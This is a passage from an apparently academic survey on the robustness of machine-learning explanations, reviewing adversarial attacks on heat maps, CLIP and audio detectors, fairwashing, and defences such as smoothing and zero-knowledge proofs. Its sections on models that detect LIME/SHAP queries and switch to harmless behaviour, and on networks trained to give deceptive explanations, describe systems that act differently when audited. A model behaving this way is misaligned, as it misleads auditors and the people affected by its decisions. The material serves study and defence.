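All three constraints allow one explanation to be rescaled by a positive number before the comparison. Combining the four restrictions with the three constraints gives twelve notions, some of which imply others. A constraint that holds for all pairs also holds for nearby pairs, and one that holds for nearby pairs also holds for nearby pairs in the same class. Equal explanations are also similar and satisfy the Lipschitz constraint.

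A Lipschitz constraint also limits the total change within a radius. If the explanations differ by at most K times the distance, and the distance is at most δ, they differ by at most Kδ. For example, with K = 2 and δ = 0.01, no attribution can move by more than 0.02. Local Lipschitz robustness therefore implies local similarity for any ε of at least Kδ. (The printed lemma reverses this inequality, but its proof and diagram have it right.) The reverse implication doesn't hold, because an explanation that jumps by 0.01 at a kink is locally similar for ε = 0.01 but has an unbounded Lipschitz ratio there.

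Some requirements are much stricter than they look. Suppose that all inputs within δ of each other must have equal explanations. If the input space is connected, every input must then have the same explanation, because a chain of steps shorter than δ links any two inputs and the explanation can't change at any step. An explanation that never changes is useless. In a convex space, the same argument extends a Lipschitz constraint on nearby pairs to all pairs. The argument fails under the class restriction, because a class can consist of disconnected regions.

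These arguments require the constraint to hold everywhere. Many papers define robustness only around one given input, which is weaker and often more practical. The lending model's gradient is constant within 0.0071 of applicant A, so it meets the strictest constraint there. Nearly every other applicant also has a radius within which the gradient is constant, but that radius shrinks towards zero near the kink, so no single radius works for all applicants.

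The classification explains why results with the same name can't always be compared. Noppel and Wressnegger found that one paper defines "attributional robustness" as a Lipschitz constraint, while papers by Ivankay and colleagues and by Sarkar and colleagues define it as similar explanations for nearby inputs of the same class. A gradient that jumps slightly at every kink could satisfy the second definition but not the first.

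They also found that no notion suits every threat. The class restriction is enough against an attacker who leaves the prediction unchanged, but not against one who changes both the prediction and the explanation. An attacker who wants to change the prediction but keep the explanation the same benefits from a robust explanation, because it would not reveal the attack.

### Stable predictions with unstable explanations

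A robust prediction can have an explanation that isn't robust, as applicants A and B show. An explanation can also stay the same when a small change in the input flips the prediction. An applicant with an income of 1.005 and savings of 0.5 gets the loan, and one with an income of 0.995 and the same savings doesn't, but both have the gradient (1, 0).

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found such a mismatch in models that detect phishing links and network intrusions. They compared random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, with XGBoost, which adds up small corrections from one tree after another. Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy under attack as the perturbation grows from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. They also measured the average change in SHAP values after each perturbation, which they call drift.

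The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by changing each input slightly and observing the effect. On phishing links it barely changed XGBoost's predictions, with an index of 0.980 compared with an accuracy of 0.981 on unchanged data. The high index doesn't show that the model is robust, because a decision tree's output is flat between its thresholds. ZOO's gradient estimates were therefore close to zero, and its perturbations were practically random. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that work, lowered the index to 0.362. ZOO's results still support separating the two properties, because its perturbations shifted the SHAP values substantially while barely changing the predictions.

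The size of that effect is less certain. Rajhans and Khawarev summarise drift in an explainability stability index:

ESI = 1 − average over perturbation sizes of (drift / drift at the largest size)

If drift grew in proportion to the perturbation, the index would be 0.5. On phishing links it was 0.111 for XGBoost and 0.287 for the random forest, so most of the drift was already present at small perturbations. On encrypted network traffic it was 0.056 for XGBoost. If drift never falls as perturbations grow, this is about the lowest value possible with the ten perturbation sizes tested, so the smallest nonzero perturbation caused nearly all of the drift.

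Because each model's drift is divided by its own maximum, a model whose SHAP values barely move can get the same index as one whose values change completely. Rajhans and Khawarev therefore recommend the index more for studying one model across perturbation sizes than for comparing models. Most of their figures come from a single run. When they repeated the comparison with five random seeds on one dataset, the gap between the two kinds of model was 0.025 ± 0.082, which is inconclusive. An analyst who sorts security alerts by their top three features would learn more from the top-3 overlap than from the index.

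## Changing the explanation by changing the input

In the loan example, applicants A (income 1.01, savings 1.00) and B (income 1.00, savings 1.01) get the same score, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Anyone who can alter an application by 0.01 in each field can choose which explanation the bank sees without changing the decision. Researchers have attacked the explanations of much larger networks in the same way, including ones that classify photographs, match pictures with text and detect synthetic music.

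### The attacker's aims

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by what the attacker wants to happen to the prediction and to the explanation.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | stays the same | changes |
| Explanation-preserving | changes | stays the same |
| Dual | changes | changes |

A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation without changing the prediction, which misleads people about the reasons for the output. An explanation-preserving attack makes the prediction wrong but keeps the explanation people would expect for the right one, which hides the error. A dual attack changes both the prediction and the explanation.

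Attacks that change the explanation also differ in how precise their goal is. An untargeted attack tries to make the explanation as different as possible from the original. A targeted attack tries to produce an explanation the attacker chose in advance. Noppel and Wressnegger add a semi-targeted type, in which the goal depends on the original explanation. For example, the attacker may want to invert a heat map so that the important areas look unimportant.

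The lending model's gradient has only two possible values here, so disturbing it is the same as steering it to a chosen value. A heat map has thousands of pixels, so making it match a chosen picture is much harder than scrambling it. Some targets, such as a map that gives every pixel zero, may even be impossible. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that an attacker can avoid implausible targets by using the model's genuine explanation of another input as the target.

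### The first attacks on heat maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, proposed what Baniecki and Biecek consider the first adversarial attack on explanations. It searches for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and no change in the predicted class

Here I is the heat map and D measures the difference between two maps. Ghorbani and colleagues scale each map so that its values add up to 1, because otherwise an attack could succeed just by enlarging every value. They tried three versions of D:

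- The top-k attack takes importance away from the k pixels that originally had the most.
- The mass-center attack moves the map's center of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack concentrates importance in a region that the attacker chooses.

The attack takes 300 small steps, each in a direction that increases D, and limits each pixel's total change to ε. It then keeps the image with the largest D among those with the same predicted class as the original.

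Ghorbani and colleagues tested the first two versions on 512 photographs that a small classifier, SqueezeNet, had labeled correctly. They attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares the input with a reference. With ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, the maps changed drastically. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack. In one example of the targeted version, the network still recognized a trailer truck, but the heat map highlighted a cloud above it.

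Random changes also had a large effect by one measure. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added 8 to or subtracted 8 from each pixel's value, the maps before and after the change shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. But the overall shape of the maps hardly changed, so the low overlap exaggerates the difference a viewer would notice. The shift in the maps' center of mass best matched visible changes, and by that measure the designed attacks were much stronger than random noise.

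The team also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training examples affected it most. The network in this test distinguished roses from sunflowers. After a single step with ε = 8, an average of only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can dictate the entire heat map. Their attack changes the image x into x′ by minimising

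‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, hᵗ is the target explanation, g is the network's output, and γ sets how much a change in the output counts. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second holds the output in place. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the heat map of a photograph of a cat. In another, the heat map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

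Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which adds learned patterns to the backward pass. They tested each method on VGG-16, a standard photograph classifier, using 100 random pairs of images. The altered explanations closely resembled their targets, the altered images looked very similar to the originals, and the predicted class never changed. The median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other network designs.

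Both teams needed full access to the network because their attacks calculate how the explanation changes with each pixel. This calculation doesn't work directly on a ReLU network. For example, a tiny change to applicant A's numbers leaves the gradient at exactly (1, 0), so the attacker can't tell which changes would alter the explanation. Both teams therefore searched on a copy of the network that used a smooth function called softplus instead of ReLU, then used the images they found on the original network.

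### Why a small change can turn the gradient

In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at the border between two regions but the score doesn't, so an attacker can move an input across the border without changing its score, as with applicants A and B. In a smooth network, the gradient has no jumps, and a small perturbation δ changes it by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives.

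Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the size of this change partly to the number of inputs. They consider a network with a single unit, S = q(w · x), whose gradient is q′(w · x) times w. As in ordinary adversarial attacks, tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in w · x, and therefore in the gradient. Consistent with this, their attacks were less effective on small images than on large ones.

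The single-unit example is incomplete because all the entries of its gradient change by the same factor, so the scaled heat map doesn't change. A heat map can change shape only if the score depends on at least two different weighted sums of the inputs, as it does in the lending model. In the single-unit network, the input direction that most affects the gradient is also the one that most affects the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in deeper networks the two directions can be at right angles, so an attacker can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

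Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the inputs with a given score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the score constant, and the gradient turns as the surface bends. A car on a winding road is similar, since its heading can't change by more than the sharpness of the tightest bend times the distance driven. For a network with softplus units, they prove that

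‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

where

- p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same score;
- n is the gradient, rescaled to length 1;
- λmax is the surface's strongest curvature near p;
- d is the distance between the two inputs, measured along the surface;
- C is a constant that depends on the network's weights;
- β is the sharpness of softplus, defined as softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β.

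The proof assumes that the nearby part of the surface is connected and that the gradient's length stays above some minimum there. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound goes to infinity.

The lending model is the simplest example. The applicants who score 1.01 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle where income and savings both equal 1.01. Applicants A and B are on different lines, each 0.01 from the corner. They are 0.014 apart in a straight line but 0.02 apart along the surface. The surface bends only at the corner, where its curvature is infinite.

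Softplus rounds off the corner. A and B still have almost the same score, and we can compare the bound with the actual change.

| β | Strongest curvature | Distance from A to B along the curve | Bound on the change in n | Actual change in n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.0141 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 71 | 0.0147 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 707 | 0.0189 | 13.4 | 1.41 |

The bound is almost exact at β = 10 but useless at β = 1,000, where it exceeds 2, the most that two vectors of length 1 can differ. A high bound therefore doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, but a low bound guarantees that the gradient can't change direction much. Dombrowski and colleagues used this guarantee to propose smoothing as a defence. They proved the theorem only for the gradient, though their experiments suggested a similar result for LRP and the other propagation methods.

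### Attacks without the weights

Many companies keep their model's weights secret, so an attack that needs them is often impractical. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, proposed an attack that uses only the model's predictions and explanations. It has four steps:

1. Submit the original image and note the class with the second-highest probability.
2. From a collection of images of that class, pick the one that the model classifies most confidently.
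3. Get the model's explanation for that second image and select the pixel values with the highest positive attributions.
4. Blend those values faintly into the same positions in the original image, with a weight α between 0.03 and 0.15.

The attack requires no search, but the attacker must be able to get explanations for their own images. Pesce and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a transformer. They measured the total absolute change in the attributions as a percentage of the original total. If the total stays the same, this percentage can't exceed 200. The following results compare the attack with random noise for DeepLIFT SHAP at α = 0.06.

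| Share of positive attributions used | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45.4% | 21.6% | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| 20% | 129.3% | 68.7% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| 80% | 156.9% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 72.1% |

The attack clearly beats noise on the transformer. On ResNet-18 its advantage is small, and noise does better when the attack uses few pixels. The attack also disturbs predictions more. With 20% of the attributions, it changed ResNet-18's confidence by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for noise. The noise matched to α = 0.12 changed the explanation by 77.0% and the confidence by 2.9 points. It therefore changed the explanation more and the confidence less than the weaker attack did, although stronger noise is easier to see. The ResNet-18 results are better evidence that almost any disturbance changes explanations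 than that this attack is especially effective.

Pesce and colleagues contrast their method with earlier ones that needed the model's weights or many steps, but some earlier attacks did not need the weights. Baniecki and Biecek list two, by Tamam and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, that use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly make random changes and keep the most successful ones.

### Models that match pictures with text

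The model CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture, it chooses the text whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. A common heat map for CLIP shows how similar the embedding of each patch of the picture is to the chosen text's embedding. The prediction, however, comes from a single embedding of the whole picture.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) exploits this difference with an attack called X-Shift. The attack alters pixels to make some patches more similar to a text the attacker chooses, such as "ground", while a second term in the objective keeps the prediction at, for example, "bench". Other terms sharpen the heat map and make the chosen text dominate in every patch.

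They tested three versions of CLIP on three collections of photographs and compared the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack. They measured the overlap as intersection over union, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The average change in predicted probability never exceeded 0.004.

| Photographs | Intersection over union | Share of top patches that stayed on top |
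|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 62% to 71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 71% to 76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 84% to 93% |

The last column can be calculated from the second if both sets have the same size. Babadi and Karimipour conclude that an attacker can manipulate CLIP's explanations arbitrarily, but the average effect they report is more modest. Even on ImageNet, most of the top patches remained among the top patches.

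Their test of the attack's parts is also hard to reconcile with their account of it. A version without the main explanation term had an overlap of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack and 0.82 for the explanation term alone. A lower overlap means a larger change, so the version that was supposed to leave the heat map alone changed it most. One possible reason is that it kept the term that makes the new text dominate in every patch.

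Babadi and Karimipour write that X-Shift needs no access to the model's parameters, but each step uses the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. An attacker can calculate this gradient for CLIP because its weights are public. To attack a private model, the attacker would have to prepare the image on a public model and hope that it also works on the private one. Babadi and Karimipour tested this between versions of CLIP and found an overlap of 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the version they attacked directly.

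### Audio deepfake detectors

Audio deepfake detectors classify recordings as real or synthetic, and a heat map can show which moments and frequencies led to the classification. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) attacked the Grad-CAM and LRP explanations of three detectors on 100 recordings from a dataset of real and synthetic songs. Their attacks need the detector's gradients and second derivatives.

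A small change to a sound wave can be easy to hear, so limiting its size isn't enough to hide it. But loud sounds mask quieter ones. Kitłowski and colleagues calculated from each recording how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before a listener would notice, and penalised only the part of the added sound above that threshold. They compared this attack with an adapted X-Shift and a standard attack that doesn't account for human hearing.

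They scored each attack by multiplying how far the heat map moved by the sound quality, and gave a score of zero if the verdict changed. They then ranked the nine combinations of detector and attack, with rank 1 for the explanation that was easiest to manipulate. The sound quality in the next table is PESQ, a software estimate that runs from −0.5 to 4.5.

| Detector | Design | Quality, masked attack | Quality, standard attack | Average rank |
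|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | attention | 4.06 | 2.77 | 3.00 |
| VGGish | convolutional | 4.43 | 2.84 | 4.17 |
| SpecTTTra | attention | 3.77 | 2.76 | 7.83 |

Each detector appears in three combinations, so the highest possible average is 8, and SpecTTTra was close to it. Kitłowski and colleagues suggest that SpecTTTra resists manipulation because it tracks patterns over long stretches of time, which dilutes a small disturbance. They also conclude that attention-based detectors are easier to steer than convolutional ones, based on the directions in which the heat maps moved. The ranks don't support this as a general rule, because the most fragile and the most resistant detector both use attention. The ranks also don't measure how large the differences are, and an attack scores worse if it adds audible noise, even if it moved the heat map a long way.

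Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than classical and acoustic music with many silences, probably because a busy recording masks more added noise.

### Whether the explanation or the model is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues raise an objection to the usual reading of their results. A gradient is meant to measure the network's sensitivity at one input, and it does so correctly before and after the attack. On this view, the network is unstable and the explanation accurately reflects that instability. The loan example supports this view, since the two applicants' scores do respond to different inputs.

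But people rarely use an explanation as a statement about a single point. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who sees that a model called a tissue image malignant because of one area. The doctor might take a biopsy there or look for the same feature in other patients. If the explanation for an identical-looking image would have highlighted a different area, the doctor has drawn a bad conclusion from a correct gradient. Subhash and colleagues observed that readers assume an explanation also holds for similar cases. A bank could make A's gradient safer to use by adding that it holds only for changes of up to about 0.007.

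The objection is also weaker for explanations that don't measure sensitivity. CLIP's heat map may show the similarity of every patch correctly, before and after an attack. But people read the map as the reason for the prediction, which comes from a different embedding. An attack that changes the map without changing the prediction is evidence against that reading.

Altered explanations can affect people's decisions. Baniecki and Biecek cite a study by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 online workers judged whether a model had classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly. Many were fooled by explanations that the researchers had manipulated directly, without attacking the reviews. Whether the explanation method or the network is at fault makes little difference to someone who has been misled, but it matters more to developers, who, according to Baniecki and Biecek, still disagree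 about whether to repair explanation methods or train more robust models.

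## Changing the explanation by changing the model or the report

A bank can mislead its customers without altering their applications. It owns the model, so it can pick one whose explanations look acceptable, and it also writes the report that the customer receives.

### Two models with the same decisions

Suppose a bank records a protected attribute x1, such as sex, as 1 or 0, and also records a second feature x2 that equals x1 for every real applicant. The second feature is then a perfect proxy for the first. The bank approves anyone with a score above 0.5 and can choose between two models:

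s(x1, x2) = x1

g(x1, x2) = x2

Every real applicant is either (1, 1) or (0, 0), so both models approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The gradient of s is (1, 0), which exposes the discrimination, while the gradient of g is (0, 1), which is zero for the protected attribute.

This explanation describes g correctly. The model never uses x1, so mistyping an applicant's sex would not change the decision. But a rejected applicant probably wants to know whether the bank treats people of her sex worse, and it does. Under both models, the approval rate is 100% for one sex and 0% for the other. The gradient correctly shows which inputs the formula uses, but it misleads anyone who takes it as evidence about who gets loans.

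The bank could also use the model a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 for any number a. This model makes the same decisions and has the gradient (a, 1 − a). If a is −5, the gradient is (−5, 6), which suggests that the bank penalises the group it favours. The data determine only the sum of the two entries, because x1 and x2 never change separately in real applicants.

### Slopes that the data leave open

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) showed that the same freedom exists in much larger models. Real data usually fill only a small part of the input space, called the data manifold. Most combinations of pixel values, for example, look like static rather than a photograph. Training determines how a model's score changes along the manifold but does little to constrain the slope in directions that lead off it.

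Suppose an input has D numbers, but real inputs vary in only d independent directions. Anders and colleagues prove that for any model and any target explanation, there is another model that gives exactly the same outputs on the manifold of real inputs and whose gradient is close to the target. If no entry of the gradient or the target is larger than 0.5 in size, the mean squared error between them is at most d/D, because the new model's gradient matches the target exactly in the D − d free directions and has a squared error of at most 1 in each of the others. With 10,000 pixels and 100 independent directions, the bound is 0.01. The result also covers gradient times input and LRP with the ε-rule.

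In their lending example, a bank scores applicants by sex (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

| | Sex | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
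| New weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| New gradient times input, for a man with income 1 | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 |

Ignoring signs, sex's share of this man's total attribution has fallen from 90% to about 0.1%. The weight on sex is still 0.9, but its contribution looks negligible beside two huge contributions that almost cancel. An auditor who read the weights would probably notice this, but a customer who saw a bar chart of the most important features would not.

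For neural networks, nobody can write down the altered model directly, so Anders and colleagues trained it. They penalised differences between its outputs and the original network's, and between its explanations and a target heat map shaped like the number 42. They used small pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects. The new heat maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network manipulated the explanations from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on images that weren't used in training. Anders and colleagues also propose a defence that keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold.

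### Models that recognise a test

LIME and SHAP explain a model by querying it on artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that recognise such inputs and treat them differently:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model that the owner wants to use, and ψ is a harmless one. The detector is a random forest trained to tell real records from copies altered in the same way that LIME or SHAP would alter them.

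Slack and colleagues tested the attack on data about 6,172 criminal defendants from COMPAS, 1,994 US communities and their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model used only race in the first two datasets and only sex in the third. The harmless model used a made-up feature unrelated to race in the first two and the size of repayments relative to income in the third. The first two columns of results show how often the attack replaced the sensitive feature with another one as the top-ranked feature.

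| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with the biased model, LIME attack | Agreement with the biased model, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack on LIME changed none of the model's decisions on the test data, but the attack on SHAP changed a quarter of the predictions on the communities data, so the owner had to give up some of the discrimination to hide the rest. The attack on SHAP was also less effective when the harmless model used two made-up features, removing race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, the requirement that SHAP's values add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features.

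The attack needs a good detector, which the researchers scored by F1, a measure that combines the share of artificial inputs it catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The attack on LIME worked well only above an F1 of about 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45 but needed a very accurate detector to hide race completely. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood didn't help the auditor, but switching methods did, because models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. Researchers were still working on defences years later, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

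### Fine-tuned networks and trained attention

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had earlier altered large photograph classifiers. They trained three already trained networks a little further, adding a penalty on the heat maps. One version of the penalty pushed the heat towards the frame of the picture, whatever the picture showed. The next table gives the share of 10,000 test images on which this succeeded, by a threshold Heo and colleagues set, and the accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

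| Network | Success, Grad-CAM | Success, LRP | Original accuracy | Accuracy after Grad-CAM attack | Accuracy after LRP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 83.2% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 26.6% | 74.4% | 73.7% | 72.5% |

A more ambitious version of the attack was meant to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in composite pictures of both. With LRP, the swap succeeded on about 95% of the test images for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121. Producing a particular false explanation is therefore harder than producing a useless one, as it is for attacks on the input.

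Heo and colleagues also tested whether the altered networks had started to use different pixels. They ran a version of the deletion test on DenseNet121, disturbing pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM maps. When they followed the original network's heat maps, the scores of the original and altered networks fell almost identically. When they followed the altered network's heat maps, the scores fell less than with a random order. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same pixels, and its new explanations were wrong about which ones mattered. The gradient of g, by contrast, described g correctly.

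It also gives auditors a possible way to detect the manipulation without seeing the original network. Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator can't do this, and they found that adding noise to the weights didn't expose the manipulation. But the deletion test needs only the altered network, and a heat map that ranks pixels worse than chance is suspicious.

Owners can also manipulate attention. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues did this during training, so the model itself produces the deceptive weights. This avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to chosen words, such as words that reveal a person's gender. The model can still use those words, because a tiny weight on a large value can contribute a lot. Earlier layers can also copy information about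 a penalised word to its neighbours, which the penalty doesn't cover.

### Weaknesses that both kinds of explanation share

Both model-derived and surrogate explanations depend on how the model behaves away from real data, where an owner can change it with little or no loss of accuracy. The model g = x2 makes both kinds misleading. Its gradient and the slopes of a LIME-style linear fit are both (0, 1), as are the Shapley values of an applicant with (1, 1) if absent features count as zero. All three methods depend on how the model's output would change if x1 changed and x2 did not, which never occurs in the data.

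Attacks on explanations differ in how much of the model an owner has to change. An owner can alter a gradient by changing only the function's slope at the data points. To manipulate LIME or SHAP explanations, the owner must also change the values the function returns over the wider region from which these methods draw their queries. Averaging gradients over such a region, as SmoothGrad does, similarly forces the owner to change more of the model. Heo and colleagues had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses) to make SmoothGrad maps look convincingly altered.

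Explanations can avoid the problem by using only real data, but they lose some information. One version of Shapley values replaces an absent feature by averaging over real cases that share the features still present. If each group contains half of the applicants, this version gives an approved applicant 0.25 for x1 and 0.25 for x2, under both s and g. The bank can no longer hide the protected attribute by switching models. But a bank whose model doesn't use that attribute gets the same explanation as one whose model uses nothing else. Rudin made a similar objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

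### Reports that need not come from the model

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) separates two sources of deception: the model's decisions and the method that explains them. An owner who controls the explanation method can leave a discriminatory model unchanged and alter only the report.

Aïvodji and colleagues named this risk in *Fairwashing* (2019). Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches many short rule lists for one that agrees closely with an unfair black box but looks fairer. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) defines the attack more exactly. The model's owner starts with a "suing group", the people whose outcomes need explaining, and looks for an interpretable model that is fairer than the black box by some measure. Fidelity is the share of the group for whom the two models agree.

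A rule list can have high fidelity to a model and still understate a gap in how the model treats two groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 40 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, a gap of 40 percentage points. The lender then publishes a rule list that matches the model's decisions for 90 of the 100 applicants. If the rules decline five men the model approved and approve five women it declined, they approve 35 men and 25 women. The gap now appears to be 20 points, and the lender can truthfully claim 90% fidelity. At 80% fidelity, the gap could disappear.

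Checking the rule list against new applicants may not expose the attack. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* found that such explanations can also rationalise later decisions about people outside the suing group and can transfer to other black boxes.

An owner may not need a special algorithm either. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that explanation methods often disagree, so the owner can pick a convenient result. In its example, a bank that favours one demographic group tells a rejected applicant that double the income would have secured the loan. The bank doesn't mention that belonging to the favoured group would also have secured it, though both statements can be true of the model.

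### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, turn these observations into a general argument against relying on post-hoc explanations when the provider and the recipient want different things. It concerns local explanations of individual decisions, and it can be set out in six steps:

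1. In disputes over loans, jobs or university places, the provider has an incentive to give an explanation that nobody can contest, whether or not it is informative.
2. People can use an explanation to build trust, contest a decision or do better next time only if it is correct.
3. A complicated black box has no single true reason for a decision. Each method measures a different property of the function, and no known right answer exists to choose between them.
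4. The provider can therefore influence the explanation through the choice of method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data.
5. An outsider can't show that the chosen explanation is wrong, because it comes from a method that experts accept.
6. Checking even whether an explanation fits the model requires permission to query the model. An examiner who has that permission can test the decisions directly and doesn't need the explanation.

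Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are at best trivial and at worst harmful in these disputes. They exempt cooperative settings, such as debugging and scientific research, where everyone wants the most informative explanation.

They support step 4 with experiments on small public datasets. Many of these experiments use counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For German loan applicants, a common black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals per person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that made the same decision. On diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different for a patient on whom they agreed. Bordt and colleagues also constructed an example in which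 different reference data moved almost all the credit from one feature to another, much as the choice of baseline did for applicant A's integrated gradients.

Step 3 needs a qualification. "Why was I rejected?" may have no unique answer, but a more precise question such as "Would I have been approved with €10,000 more income?" does, which limits what the provider can truthfully say. The recipient's remaining problem is that the provider chooses which of many true statements to disclose. A regulator could reduce that freedom by prescribing the question in advance.

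Step 6 is persuasive for discrimination. An examiner who runs real records through the models s and g will find, without reading any explanation, that both approve 100% of one group and 0% of the other. The records must be real or realistic. If the examiner invents applicants whose x1 and x2 differ, g will not appear to discriminate, and a model like Slack and colleagues' might detect that the applicants are invented. Bordt and colleagues recommend that the examiner choose an independent dataset.

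But a rejected applicant can't learn from a fairness audit what to change, and usually can't query the model, so step 6 makes explanations redundant only for the examiner. Full access to the code and training data would help catch deliberate tricks. Bordt and colleagues doubt that it would settle disputes over ordinary design choices, since an examiner can hardly prove that a developer should have picked a different architecture. They expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this in a dispute.

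### Committed models and cryptographic proofs

A bank that keeps its model secret could make decisions with one model and explain them with another. Publishing the model would prevent this, but the bank may have commercial or legal reasons not to. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let a customer check an explanation without seeing the model.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later find other weights that match it. For each application, the bank sends the customer the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer verify that the bank ran the agreed calculation on the committed weights, without revealing anything else about them.

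The proof has to cover every part of LIME that the bank could tamper with:

- The bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and together these determine the artificial inputs, so the bank can't keep sampling until it gets a convenient explanation.
- The proof shows that the committed model produced the score for each artificial input.
- The proof doesn't repeat the fitting of the linear model. It checks that the result is within a small, calculable distance of the best possible fit, which is cheaper.

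Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets about income and credit, with 300 artificial inputs per explanation. For small neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first searches for the nearest applicant with the opposite decision took almost 5 minutes. These times seem acceptable for a loan, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and the bank's side of the calculation ran on a server with 64 processors. A large model would need much more computation.

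The system prevents the bank from swapping models, inventing a report or adjusting LIME's settings for each customer. As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, it can't prevent the bank from committing to a manipulated model. Both g and a model that recognises LIME's queries would pass every check. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof that the bank trained the model by a stated procedure. That would expose a hidden penalty on explanations, but it wouldn't rule out g, because a bank can get g honestly by leaving x1 out of the training data. In terms of Bordt and colleagues' argument, the proofs stop the provider from making choices case by case but leave it free to make them before the commitment.

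### Legal rights to an explanation

EU law gives people some rights to an explanation in the kind of dispute that Bordt and colleagues describe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR, and wrote that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what the regulation requires.

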